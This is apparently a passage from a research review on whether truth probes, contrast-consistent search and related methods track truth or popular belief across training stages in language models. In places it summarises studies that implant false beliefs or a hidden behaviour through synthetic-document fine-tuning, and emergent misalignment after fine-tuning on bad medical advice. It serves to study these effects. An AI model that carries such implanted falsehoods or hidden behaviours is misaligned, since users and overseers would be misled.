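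Probe studies of misconceptions have looked at individual checkpoints. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained linear probes on LLaMA-7B using 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA. Because the training labels covered the misconceptions, these probes test whether truth can be decoded on those questions, but not whether a probe trained only on ordinary facts would follow truth or human belief on them.

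*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) describes a detector that reads prediction errors from a model's activations. The strength of its signal changed little between the base and instruct versions of five of the six models. On false answers that the models gave confidently to TruthfulQA questions, the detector was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.499 in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and 0.568 in Mistral 7B Instruct. The paper compared base and instruct models only on prediction errors, so it doesn't show whether post-training affected the detection of misconceptions.

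The closest comparison across training stages involves a single user's opinion. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) gave models science and mathematics questions and an invented biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, then tested whether the probes could distinguish cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from matched cases in which it kept its own. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-weight Llama models, and 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, for the chat versions.

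This fits the idea that training on approval weakens the truth signal where it conflicts with what a user thinks. However, the chat models had also been through SFT. The user's opinion was in the prompt, whereas a model absorbs popular misconceptions from its training text. The model's own first answer was treated as the truth, whether or not it was right.

Ying and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all their datasets together, including the answers that deferred to the user, did well on every one. The chat model therefore had a suitable direction, although probes trained on other kinds of truth had missed it. Similarly, if a probe trained on ordinary facts follows popular belief instead of truth on topics where the two differ, truth may still be decodable there. To check, the researcher should train a second probe on half of those topics and test it on the rest.

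## Whether a probe still measures the same thing after more training

A transferred probe works only if the later checkpoint still separates true from false statements along the old direction. If more training has moved that direction, the probe's scores change even though the model may distinguish the same statements as before. Refitting the probe avoids this problem by finding the direction again, but the new direction may track a different property that fits the same labels. With either probe, the truth-belief difference can therefore change for reasons unrelated to truth or popular belief.

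### A rotation that looks like a change of belief

The truth-heavy model from the first toy example shows how a transferred probe can mislead. Its activation for "Paris is in France" was (3, 1), with truth on the first axis and popular belief on the second, and its probe was the direction (6, 2). Suppose more training turns all its activations clockwise by about 53°, an angle with a cosine of 0.6 and a sine of 0.8. An activation (x, y) then becomes

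(0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y).

The sentence about Paris moves to (2.6, −1.8), and the true but disbelieved sentence about sugar moves from (3, −1) to (1, −3). All the distances between statements stay the same, so the model still represents the same two signals in the same proportions. But the old probe's score for the Paris sentence falls from 20 to 6 × 2.6 − 2 × 1.8 = 12, and its score for the sugar sentence falls from 16 to 6 × 1 − 2 × 3 = 0.

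The table shows the old probe's output after this rotation and two others of the same size. The last column is the truth-belief difference divided by the gap between ordinary true and false statements.

| Change in the activations | "Paris is in France" | "Sugar leaves children no more active" | Truth-belief difference | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 32 | 0.80 |
| Rotation towards an unused third axis | 12 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 0.80 |
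| Clockwise rotation | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anticlockwise rotation | 12 | 19.2 | 38.4 | 1.60 |

A refitted probe would give 32 and 0.80 in every row. The old probe classifies both sentences about Paris correctly in every row, so its accuracy on ordinary facts would not reveal the problem. Rescaling helps when the rotation only shrinks the scores, as in the second row, but not when the old direction measures a new mixture of truth and belief. In the last row, rescaling makes the error larger.

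Refitting can also go wrong, because the new probe may pick up a different signal. If RLHF adds a strong signal for whether a sentence sounds like something a careful assistant would write, that signal will also separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan". A refitted probe would rely on it and still classify ordinary facts perfectly, but its score for the sugar claim would depend mostly on the sentence's tone. The truth-belief difference could then change a lot even though the original truth and belief signals had not changed.

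### How much a rotation costs in practice

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both the rotation and its effect on probe performance, though for probes that detect harmful requests rather than false statements. He trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1. The direction between harmless and harmful requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

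Some loss is expected from geometry alone. If the two classes form round Gaussian clouds whose centres are d standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rotating the classes by an angle θ leaves the old probe with a separation of d cos θ. A rotation of 30° would lower an AUROC of 0.95 to about 0.92. In the four reasoning models, the angles predicted that the transferred probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available to a refitted one, and it kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation probably went into directions that the probe ignores. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and it is better to test the probe directly.

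A large angle is also weak evidence that training changed anything specific to the property in question. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and these rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. The angle also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Without rescaling, a few coordinates with very large values dominated the cosine, so it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across different splits of the data in a single model family.

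Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. A second set of prompts included harmless requests that sounded harmful. The base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models, although the AUROC on that set changed by at most 0.042. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold. A researcher who counts how many popular falsehoods a probe labels "true" could mistake such a shift for a change in belief.

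Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely changed. In a preliminary run, the activations for the same prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 between the base model and the reinforcement-trained model. Transferred probes may therefore be more reliable for a model trained only by reinforcement learning than for a chat model, which would bias a comparison between the two. Du and colleagues found that truth directions stay very similar after post-training, which suggests that what a probe measures often changes little on simple facts, but the change can be much larger.

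### Training models to play historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model trained to play a character begins to represent that character's false beliefs as true. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that people in the character's era believed and 120 on similar topics that those people would have rejected. The models were the instruct versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B.

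Two of the methods for inducing a character left the weights unchanged. One instructed the model to play the character, and the other put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, used DPO to train the model towards answers that fit a written description of the character, then fine-tuned it on the character's descriptions of itself.

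For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. After they fine-tuned the Llama model on bad medical advice, 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before.

They scored each fine-tuned model with a refitted probe, on the scale where that model's ordinary false statements average 0 and its ordinary true ones average 1. A lift of 0.10 means that a falsehood has moved a tenth of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. The results for Llama were:

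| Training | What the lift measures | Lift | Cosine between old and refitted truth directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | falsehoods the era believed | +0.05 | 0.97 or 0.82, depending on the analysis |
| Character training | falsehoods the era believed, relative to those it rejected | +0.124 at layer 30, +0.201 at layer 56 | 0.40 |
| Emergent misalignment | falsehoods that deny atrocities or praise their perpetrators | +0.28 at layer 56 | about 0.58 |

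These lifts suggest an order but are not directly comparable, because the statements and layers differ and the character-training figure is a difference between two lifts. In the emergently misaligned model, scores for ordinary false statements moved by only 0.01, so the model had not started to treat all falsehoods as true. After persona fine-tuning, the era's falsehoods scored 0.43 on average, still closer to false than true, while truths that the era accepted scored 0.86.

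The models' behaviour partly matched the probe results. When challenged, the Llama models with persona fine-tuning defended the era's falsehoods 14% of the time, while those with character training did so 62% of the time. The emergently misaligned model defended 56% of its own set of false statements. Character training therefore changed behaviour about as much as emergent misalignment did, even though it had a smaller effect on the truth scores.

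The results also depend on the choice of probe. The next table gives the lift after character training for three scoring methods, at layer 56 in Llama and layer 24 in Qwen.

| Probe and scale | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe, scale from the trained model | +0.201 | +0.089 |
| Transferred probe, scale from the original model | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Transferred probe, scale from the trained model | +0.39 | +0.08 |

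The last two rows use the same direction and differ only in scale, yet on Llama one lift is almost ten times the other. Presumably, ordinary true and false statements had moved much closer together along the old direction, so the same movement looked larger relative to the gap between them. For emergent misalignment, the transferred probe gave a larger lift than the refitted one even on the original scale. On statements denying atrocities, the lift in Llama was +0.48 with the transferred probe and +0.29 with the refitted one. A transferred probe can therefore understate the effect of one kind of training and overstate that of another.

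The two probes also gave different results for truths that the era had rejected, which resemble the true but disbelieved statements in the proposed comparison. With the refitted probe, character training lowered the scores of these truths in Llama by 0.146 relative to truths the era accepted. The transferred probe did not confirm this drop. The trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, which supports the refitted probe's result.

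A refitted probe might have learned to detect what people of the era would endorse instead of what is true. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues used their endorsement probe, which separated the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2% accuracy along a direction nearly unrelated to truth. They removed this direction from the activations and measured the lift from character training again. The lift kept 61% of its size in Llama and 78% in Qwen, so most of it did not depend on the endorsement direction.

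The endorsement probe is weaker evidence that models represent who believes what, because it could separate the statements by how plausible they sound. Many of the era's beliefs were superseded scientific theories, whereas the rejected falsehoods included invented events. The results also may not carry over to RLHF, because the character training used preferences based on a written description rather than human ratings.

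Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text, especially since the probes were trained on simple facts and the era's beliefs are plausible falsehoods. They also had to apply probes trained on plain text to statements in chat format. In Llama, the probe still worked at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92 on ordinary facts, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, so the lift of +0.201 at layer 56 is probably more trustworthy than the +0.124 at layer 30.

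### Changes that need no training

Truth directions can also change with the prompt while the weights stay the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared probes trained on plain sentences with probes trained on the same sentences preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, their negations and pairs of facts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two directions were almost at right angles. In the layers where truth directions appear, this remained true when both formats ended with the same punctuation mark. Probes from differently worded questions resembled each other, so the direction depended mostly on whether the prompt asked for a judgement.

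Directions at right angles can still carry the same information. If true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each separate them perfectly. In some layers of the Llama model, however, switching to the question format made the plain-text probe do much worse.

Base models usually read plain text, while chat models read a template with markers for the user and the assistant. A comparison that follows this habit changes the prompt and the weights together. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, report enough measurements to separate the two. They fitted a truth probe to Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents describing an AI with a hidden behaviour, and applied the old probe to the result. For the behaviour with the largest drop, the AUROCs on simple facts were:

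| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.968 | 0.835 |

A researcher who tested the original model in plain text and the fine-tuned one in chat format would see a fall of 0.165. The format alone accounts for 0.022 and the training alone for 0.032. The remaining 0.111 appears only when both change, so subtracting the format effect measured in the original model would not correct the comparison. Across the study's four behaviours, AUROC after fine-tuning averaged 0.899 in chat format.

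Even another turn in a conversation can change a probe's score. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct. The user then asked the question again. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose for 79 of 80 questions on which the model repeated a wrong answer, although the model had received no new evidence. The score seemed to depend on whether the model kept its answer rather than whether the answer was true. Results on Llama-3-8B partly supported this pattern, but four other models did not show it on new questions, so it may be uncommon.

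Probes also depend on the task. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognise when a model had answered a question correctly. Classifiers for different tasks had little in common and transferred poorly. Training on several tasks at once did not solve the problem, and neither did combining the directions from other tasks, which tested whether the target direction was a mixture of them.

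In five models, *Correctness Is a Direction* compared the directions for correct answers to school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. No pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. Answering a question about a misconception may involve a different signal from answering an ordinary science question, but differences in question format and wording could also explain the low similarities. If a probe trained on science questions fails on misconceptions, that alone isn't evidence that the model represents popular belief.

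Task dependence is a smaller problem when comparing checkpoints than when taking a single measurement, because the same statements can be used at every checkpoint. It becomes serious if training makes the model treat one group of statements as a different task. For example, a chat model might treat "Sugar makes children hyperactive" as a request for a correction but "Paris is in France" as a plain statement.

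### Implanted facts as a positive control

If a probe gives the same result at every checkpoint, the model may not have changed, or the probe may be too insensitive to detect a change. A positive control can distinguish these explanations by changing the model's belief on purpose and checking whether the probe detects it.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented a false claim as fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. One such claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then trained truth probes on unrelated facts and tested whether the probes labelled the false claim true and the original fact false.

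The probes' labels reversed for most kinds of claim, but not for claims that flatly contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Probes of this type can therefore detect at least some changes in what a model treats as true.

However, a persuasive prompt also reversed the labels without any training. The prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, while the fine-tuned ones usually kept it. A reversed probe score could therefore reflect either a lasting change or a temporary effect of the prompt.

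Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, and trained probes whose labels marked the implanted falsehoods as false. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including many that an ordinary probe would have classified as true. They missed the most plausible ones, which were all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A model might therefore still represent an implanted claim somewhat differently from a genuine fact. But the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than web text did, and the probes may have detected that instead.

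To distinguish truth from popular belief, the control would need two kinds of implanted claim. One set of documents would present an invented claim as fact. Another would say that a different invented claim is false but that most people believe it. A truth feature should respond to the first claim, and a human-belief feature to the second. If a probe trained on ordinary facts gives higher scores to both claims, it at least partly measures popular belief.

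Implanting claims can have side effects. Nutter and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether various people, companies and objects were real. Before the document training, it gave "real" an average probability 87.4 percentage points higher for real ones than for made-up ones. Afterwards, the gap was 31.4 points, even though the made-up names had not appeared in the documents. The gap fell only to 69.7 points when they trained the weight change on the base model and then added it to the post-trained model. A positive control should therefore also include unrelated falsehoods, whose scores should stay low.

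### A checking procedure

A researcher who wants to compare checkpoints could check the probes as follows:

1. Put every statement in the same plain-text format at every checkpoint. If the later models need a chat template, run all the checkpoints in both formats and report both results.
2. Fit a probe at each checkpoint, and also apply each checkpoint's probe to all the others. Transfer in both directions can reveal a mismatch that the base model's probe alone would miss.
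3. Repeat the measurement over a range of layers, chosen by how well the probes classify held-out ordinary facts. Treat a result that appears at only one layer as provisional.
4. Set the average scores of uncontested false and true statements to 0 and 1, separately for each probe, checkpoint and format. Report the size of the gap before rescaling, because dividing by a very small gap can turn noise into a large effect.
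5. Shuffle the true and false labels of the ordinary facts, refit the probes and measure their AUROC on the divergent statements at each checkpoint. Repeat this many times to see how much the AUROC changes when the labels mean nothing.
6. Do the same with random directions. Also build directions from unrelated labels, such as sentence length, and compare their rotation with that of the truth direction.
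7. Run the same procedure on a model with implanted claims to confirm that it detects a known change.

A change in both the transferred and refitted probes would be good evidence that the truth-belief difference itself has changed. If only the transferred probe shows a change, a rotation is the more likely explanation, and the cross-tests on ordinary facts may reveal it. If only the refitted probe shows a change, it may be right, as it was for truths that a character's era rejected, or its new direction may follow another property. To check for another property, the researcher could remove the suspected property's direction from the activations, as Sturgeon and colleagues did, and see how much of the change remains.

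## Which labelling unsupervised consistency methods find

Unlike ordinary truth probes, unsupervised methods use no labels. They look for a pattern that divides the statements into two groups. When several patterns fit, they tend to return the most prominent one, so they measure salience rather than decodability.

### Contrast pairs and the CCS loss

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, has five steps:

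1. Answer each yes-or-no question both ways. "Does sugar make children hyperactive? Yes" is the text x⁺, and the same question followed by "No" is x⁻. Together they form a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the final word.
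4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability p. Its direction and offset should minimise the average, over all pairs, of the loss [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².
5. Average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) for each question and compare the result with 0.5.

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so it rewards consistency. A probe could meet that condition by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Burns and colleagues trained the probe from ten random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss.

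A simpler variant drops the loss. It subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Questions on one side of zero along this direction get one answer, and the rest get the other. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this variant was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The contrast pairs therefore seem to matter much more than the consistency condition.

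The ten datasets included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, but no collection of popular misconceptions, so these accuracies can't separate truth from popular belief.

### Why truth and popular belief can have the same loss

The loss for the sugar question shows the problem:

| Labelling | p(x⁺), "Yes" | p(x⁻), "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
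| Truth | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 | 0 |
| Popular belief | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | [0.5 − (1 − 0.5)]² = 0 | min(0.5, 0.5)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any division of the questions into two groups, however arbitrary, a probe has zero loss if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" 0 for every question in one group, and the reverse in the other. They also proved that, under a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but produces any chosen labelling.

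These theorems have limits. A real CCS probe's output never quite reaches 0 or 1, so its loss only approaches zero. The theorems also don't show that a linear probe can express every labelling, but it can express both truth and popular belief if the model has linear features for them.

The relative size of the signals can then determine which one CCS finds. In the truth-heavy toy model from the first section, the "Yes" text about sugar has the activation (−3, 1) and the "No" text has (3, −1). A probe of length 1 along the truth axis gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, for a loss of 0.002. A probe of the same length along the belief axis gives 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.072. The consistency term is zero for both probes because the two activations are mirror images, so the losses differ only in the confidence term. A belief probe three times as long would also reach a loss of 0.002,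 but training usually starts from a short probe, and lengthening it along the larger signal reduces the loss faster.

PCA favours the larger signal more directly. If all four combinations of truth and belief are equally common, the differences between "Yes" and "No" in the truth-heavy model have a variance of 36 along the truth axis and 4 along the belief axis. The top component is therefore truth in this model and popular belief in the belief-heavy one.

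### A character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unsupervised methods would find a prominent feature instead of the right answer. They mainly used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews no better than chance. PCA usually separated the prompts by which word they contained, and CCS did the same from many of its 50 random starts.

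The word appears in both halves of a pair, so a probe can use it to reach a low CCS loss only by responding to a combination of the word and the answer. According to a reply under a companion post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, models encode such combinations along separate directions that remain after the averages are subtracted. A human-belief feature would be easier for CCS to use, because whether people accept a statement already changes when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

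A more realistic version added to each review a randomly chosen verdict from Alice, an expert with whom everyone agrees. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. Logistic regression with labels still worked well in all the experiments, although Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training data, which may overstate its performance. The review's sentiment was apparently still decodable but less salient than Alice's verdict.

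Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may simply have detected whether the word in Alice's verdict ("positive" or "negative") matched the final word of the prompt. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model represented her opinion.

Another test avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave the answer Alice would have given. PCA mostly gave the right answer.

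Farquhar and colleagues also compared training stages in the film-review experiment. A single mention of Alice's opinion misled the methods in Chinchilla and in T5-11B, an older Google model. In a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, they had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear effect. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the right answer more salient relative to a character's opinion. But this is only one pair of models, and the opinion came from the prompt rather than the training text.

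Salience can also change with the prompt alone. On TruthfulQA, unsupervised probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt told the model to take questions literally and not to fall for common myths. The effect was less systematic in the other models, and T5's accuracy was mostly close to chance.

Farquhar and colleagues also looked for features that track mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance. Such beliefs are closer to popular belief than Alice's verdicts are, but the search found only inconsistent classifiers with low accuracy. In a companion post, the researchers suggest several possible reasons, including a bug and a model that was too weak. Most of the researchers still put the probability that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities at about 90–95%.

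### A professor's answer and political leaning

More recent tests used base models. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared CCS, PCA and several other methods on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the task was to identify which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. A modified version added a statement to the prompt that a professor had given one of the two solutions' answers, chosen at random.

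The professor's answer reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three features. But a professor's answer is normally good evidence about a maths problem, so the model may have treated it as evidence for what was true. In that case, the methods could have been following the same feature as before.

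The political test avoids this ambiguity, because both features are properties of the statement. It uses LIAR, a dataset of comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still agreed more with the political labels. The exceptions were ensembles of PCA probes, which combined many principal components instead of using only the top one, so the factual signal may have been in less prominent components.

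One of the methods that followed political leaning was a probe trained on labelled examples of simple number comparisons. The main comparison also relies on probes trained on ordinary facts, so it could have the same problem. But an earlier truth probe trained on the same kind of "x is larger than y" sentences learned to track the order of the numbers, so a broader set of facts might give a better result. A model with 8 billion weights may also not represent whether many of the political claims are true, which would leave no truth signal to compete with political leaning.

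Neither test measures popular belief, because the professor is a single person and a left-wing claim may have many supporters or few. In an overview of their study, Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient than truth, but none of their datasets records how many people believe the statements. The tests do show that asking for the truth in the prompt doesn't ensure that an unsupervised method will find it.

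### Internal coherence maximisation on TruthfulQA

The most encouraging result on misconceptions comes from a method that doesn't use activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels that the model finds mutually predictable. The score of a set of labels is

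U = α × Σ log P(label | its statement and all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions.

The constant α, initially 50, sets the weight of predictability. A contradiction could be, for example, two different answers to the same maths problem both marked as true.

The search usually starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and resolves any contradictions. The search keeps the new label if the score rises and may keep it even if the score falls, though this becomes less likely with larger drops and as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier examples and correct their labels.

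Truth and popular belief can both produce mutually predictable labels. A model that sees many claims labelled by what people think may well infer how people would label the sugar claim. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9 under the truth labelling and 0.8 under the belief labelling, the log-probabilities sum to −10.5 and −22.3, so ICM would favour truth. If the probabilities were swapped, it would favour popular belief.

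On TruthfulQA, ICM's labels were good enough to train the base version of Llama 3.1 70B almost as well as correct labels did:

| Method | Accuracy on 1,000 test answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 92.0% |
| Fine-tuning on ICM's labels | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9% |
| CCS, best layer and better of the two signs | 63.0% |

A labelling that followed popular belief would be wrong on every divergent answer, so it could reach 90.9% accuracy only if at most 9.1% of the test answers were divergent. This is possible, since nobody measured how many people believe the benchmark's false answers, but it would be a low share for a benchmark about misconceptions. The result is therefore decent evidence that ICM mostly followed the answer key rather than popular belief.

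ICM's labels may match TruthfulQA's answer key without tracking truth. Wording patterns in the benchmark's answers, such as opening negations, make labels easier to predict from one another, which ICM rewards. The benchmark may also have been in Llama's training text, which Wen and colleagues could not check. Repeating the test with new true and false statements that are matched in wording, and whose popularity has been measured, would address both problems.

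It would also help to know whether the remaining errors were mostly popular falsehoods. Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels led to much better results than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task. Some of the errors could therefore be misconceptions that the model treats as true.

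ICM still depends on the labelling being salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than random guessing. They applied ICM only to base models, so the TruthfulQA result can't show whether preference or outcome training changes which labelling it finds.

### Choosing which end means "true"

CCS and PCA divide statements into two groups without indicating which group is true. Researchers usually settle this by choosing the sign that gives the higher accuracy on labelled data. This is harmless on ordinary facts but can hide a belief labelling on divergent statements. The next table shows the accuracy of a perfect truth labelling and a perfect belief labelling with each sign:

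| Test set | Truth labelling | Belief labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary and 10 divergent statements | 100% or 0% | 90% or 10% |
| 100 divergent statements | 100% or 0% | 0% or 100% |

On the mixed set, choosing the sign with the higher accuracy puts "Paris is in France" on the true side under either labelling, so only the ten divergent statements distinguish the two. On the purely divergent set, the same choice makes a perfect belief labelling look like a perfect truth labelling. The 63.0% for CCS on TruthfulQA is also the higher accuracy of the two signs, so that probe could have been a weak truth probe or a weak belief probe with its sign reversed.

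Burns and colleagues suggest a way to choose the sign without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false, and the group containing that claim is the false one. Grouping statements by popular belief would pass the same test, because people who believe that Paris is in France and not in Japan also reject the claim that it is in both. On a human-belief direction, the method would therefore mark the disbelieved end "false" and leave the sugar falsehood on the side marked "true".

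The sign should therefore come from ordinary facts that were not used to train the probe. The divergent statements can then show whether the labelling follows truth or popular belief.

### Questions on which people have no opinion

Burns proposed using questions beyond human knowledge to tell the two apart. On them, a human-belief feature should score the possible answers about equally, while a feature for the model's own view should score one much higher if the model encodes the answer.

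The CCS loss penalises an undecided answer by 0.25. If the training set includes questions on which people have no opinion, the loss will push even a human-belief probe towards confident answers. The researcher would have to keep those questions out of training and use them only for testing.

A deeper objection is that people, and the characters a model simulates, can be confident about things they don't know. In their companion post, Farquhar and colleagues add that the simulated entity need not be human or limited to human knowledge. A model might simulate a very knowledgeable agent that is wrong only about the question being asked. A feature for that agent's beliefs would give high-confidence predictions on hard questions and pass the test.

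Experiments also suggest that confidence is a poor sign of knowledge. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value statements that have no factual answer, and applied the methods to the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. They measured how much of the total variance in scores came from variation among the maths solutions. This share is 50% if both kinds of statement have the same distribution of scores, and close to 100% if the method gives all the political statements nearly the same intermediate score. No unsupervised method reached 60%. If the two kinds of statement had equal average scores, the political scores would have at least two-thirds of the variance of the maths scores.

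The low share has more than one explanation. CCS seems to have separated maths from politics instead of true from false. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study, also describes a prompting method that classified all politically liberal answers as correct. A confident score on a question without a known answer could therefore come from a truth feature, a simulated opinion or a simpler feature such as the topic.

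With current models, a more practical version of Burns's test would use facts that specialists know but the public doesn't, such as the symbol for astatine. If most people surveyed answer "don't know" but the model has learned the fact, a truth feature should classify it as true, while a feature for public opinion should be close to neutral. This test wouldn't rule out a feature for expert opinion, but it would help identify one for public opinion, which is the kind the sugar example concerns.

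### Measuring salience at each checkpoint

None of these studies followed the salience of truth and popular belief through successive stages of training. A researcher could do so with the following procedure:

1. Use equal numbers of statements from the four combinations of truth and belief, and keep the prompt and layers the same at every checkpoint. Within each combination, include both claims and their opposites, so that "Yes" is the true answer half the time and the believed answer half the time. Otherwise subtracting the averages could remove part of either signal.
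2. Train CCS from many random starts, say 200, and keep all the solutions. Keeping only the one with the lowest loss would hide splits like the one over Alice's answers about companies.
3. Set each solution's sign on held-out ordinary facts. Count solutions that can't classify those facts reliably as "neither", since they may have found something like the banana feature.
4. Classify the remaining solutions by whether they side with fact or popular belief on most of the held-out divergent statements, and report all three shares.
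5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random probes that have had no training.

It would be wrong to assume that half of the random probes will side with fact. If the truth signal has size T, the belief signal has size B and there is no noise, the expected share is

1 − (2/π) × arctan(B/T).

The share of random probes that label statements by truth rather than belief depends on the angle between a true, believed statement and a true, disbelieved one. This share is 80% in the truth-heavy toy model, where T = 3 and B = 1, and 20% in the belief-heavy model. It is 50% only when the two signals are equal in size. Random probes therefore roughly measure the relative size of the two signals without any training.

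Random probes can also be accurate, averaging about 75% on some easy datasets when the researcher chooses the better sign. If they carried no information, choosing the sign would raise their average accuracy on 100 statements to only about 54%. A CCS probe with 75% accuracy on one of these datasets might therefore have gained nothing from its training.

Suppose that 60% of CCS solutions match fact rather than popular belief in the base model, and 40% do after preference training. If the share of random probes that match fact also falls, popular belief has probably become larger relative to truth in the activations. If that share stays the same, the change is more likely to come from CCS training itself, for example because noise along the truth direction makes confident answers harder to reach.

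The 200 solutions all come from the same statements and the same model, so they are not independent observations. To estimate uncertainty, the researcher should draw new samples of topics and repeat the whole procedure. It would also be useful to record which principal component best separates true from false statements at each checkpoint, and which best separates believed from disbelieved ones. If truth moved from the first component to the tenth after preference training, it would have become less salient.

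## Steering as a test of which feature the model uses

Probes and unsupervised methods show what information a model's activations contain, but the model's later layers may not use that information. Activation steering tests this directly by changing a signal in the activations while keeping the prompt and weights fixed.

### The operation and its score

At a chosen layer and token position, steering replaces the activation h with

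h + λt,

where t is the direction and λ sets the strength and sign of the push. If t is the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones, λ = 1 moves the average false statement exactly onto the average true one, and λ = −1 does the reverse.

Du and colleagues had models label statements TRUE or FALSE. Let P⁻ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over the false statements before steering, and P̃⁻ the same average afterwards. The intervention effect is

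(P̃⁻ − P⁻) / (1 − P⁻),

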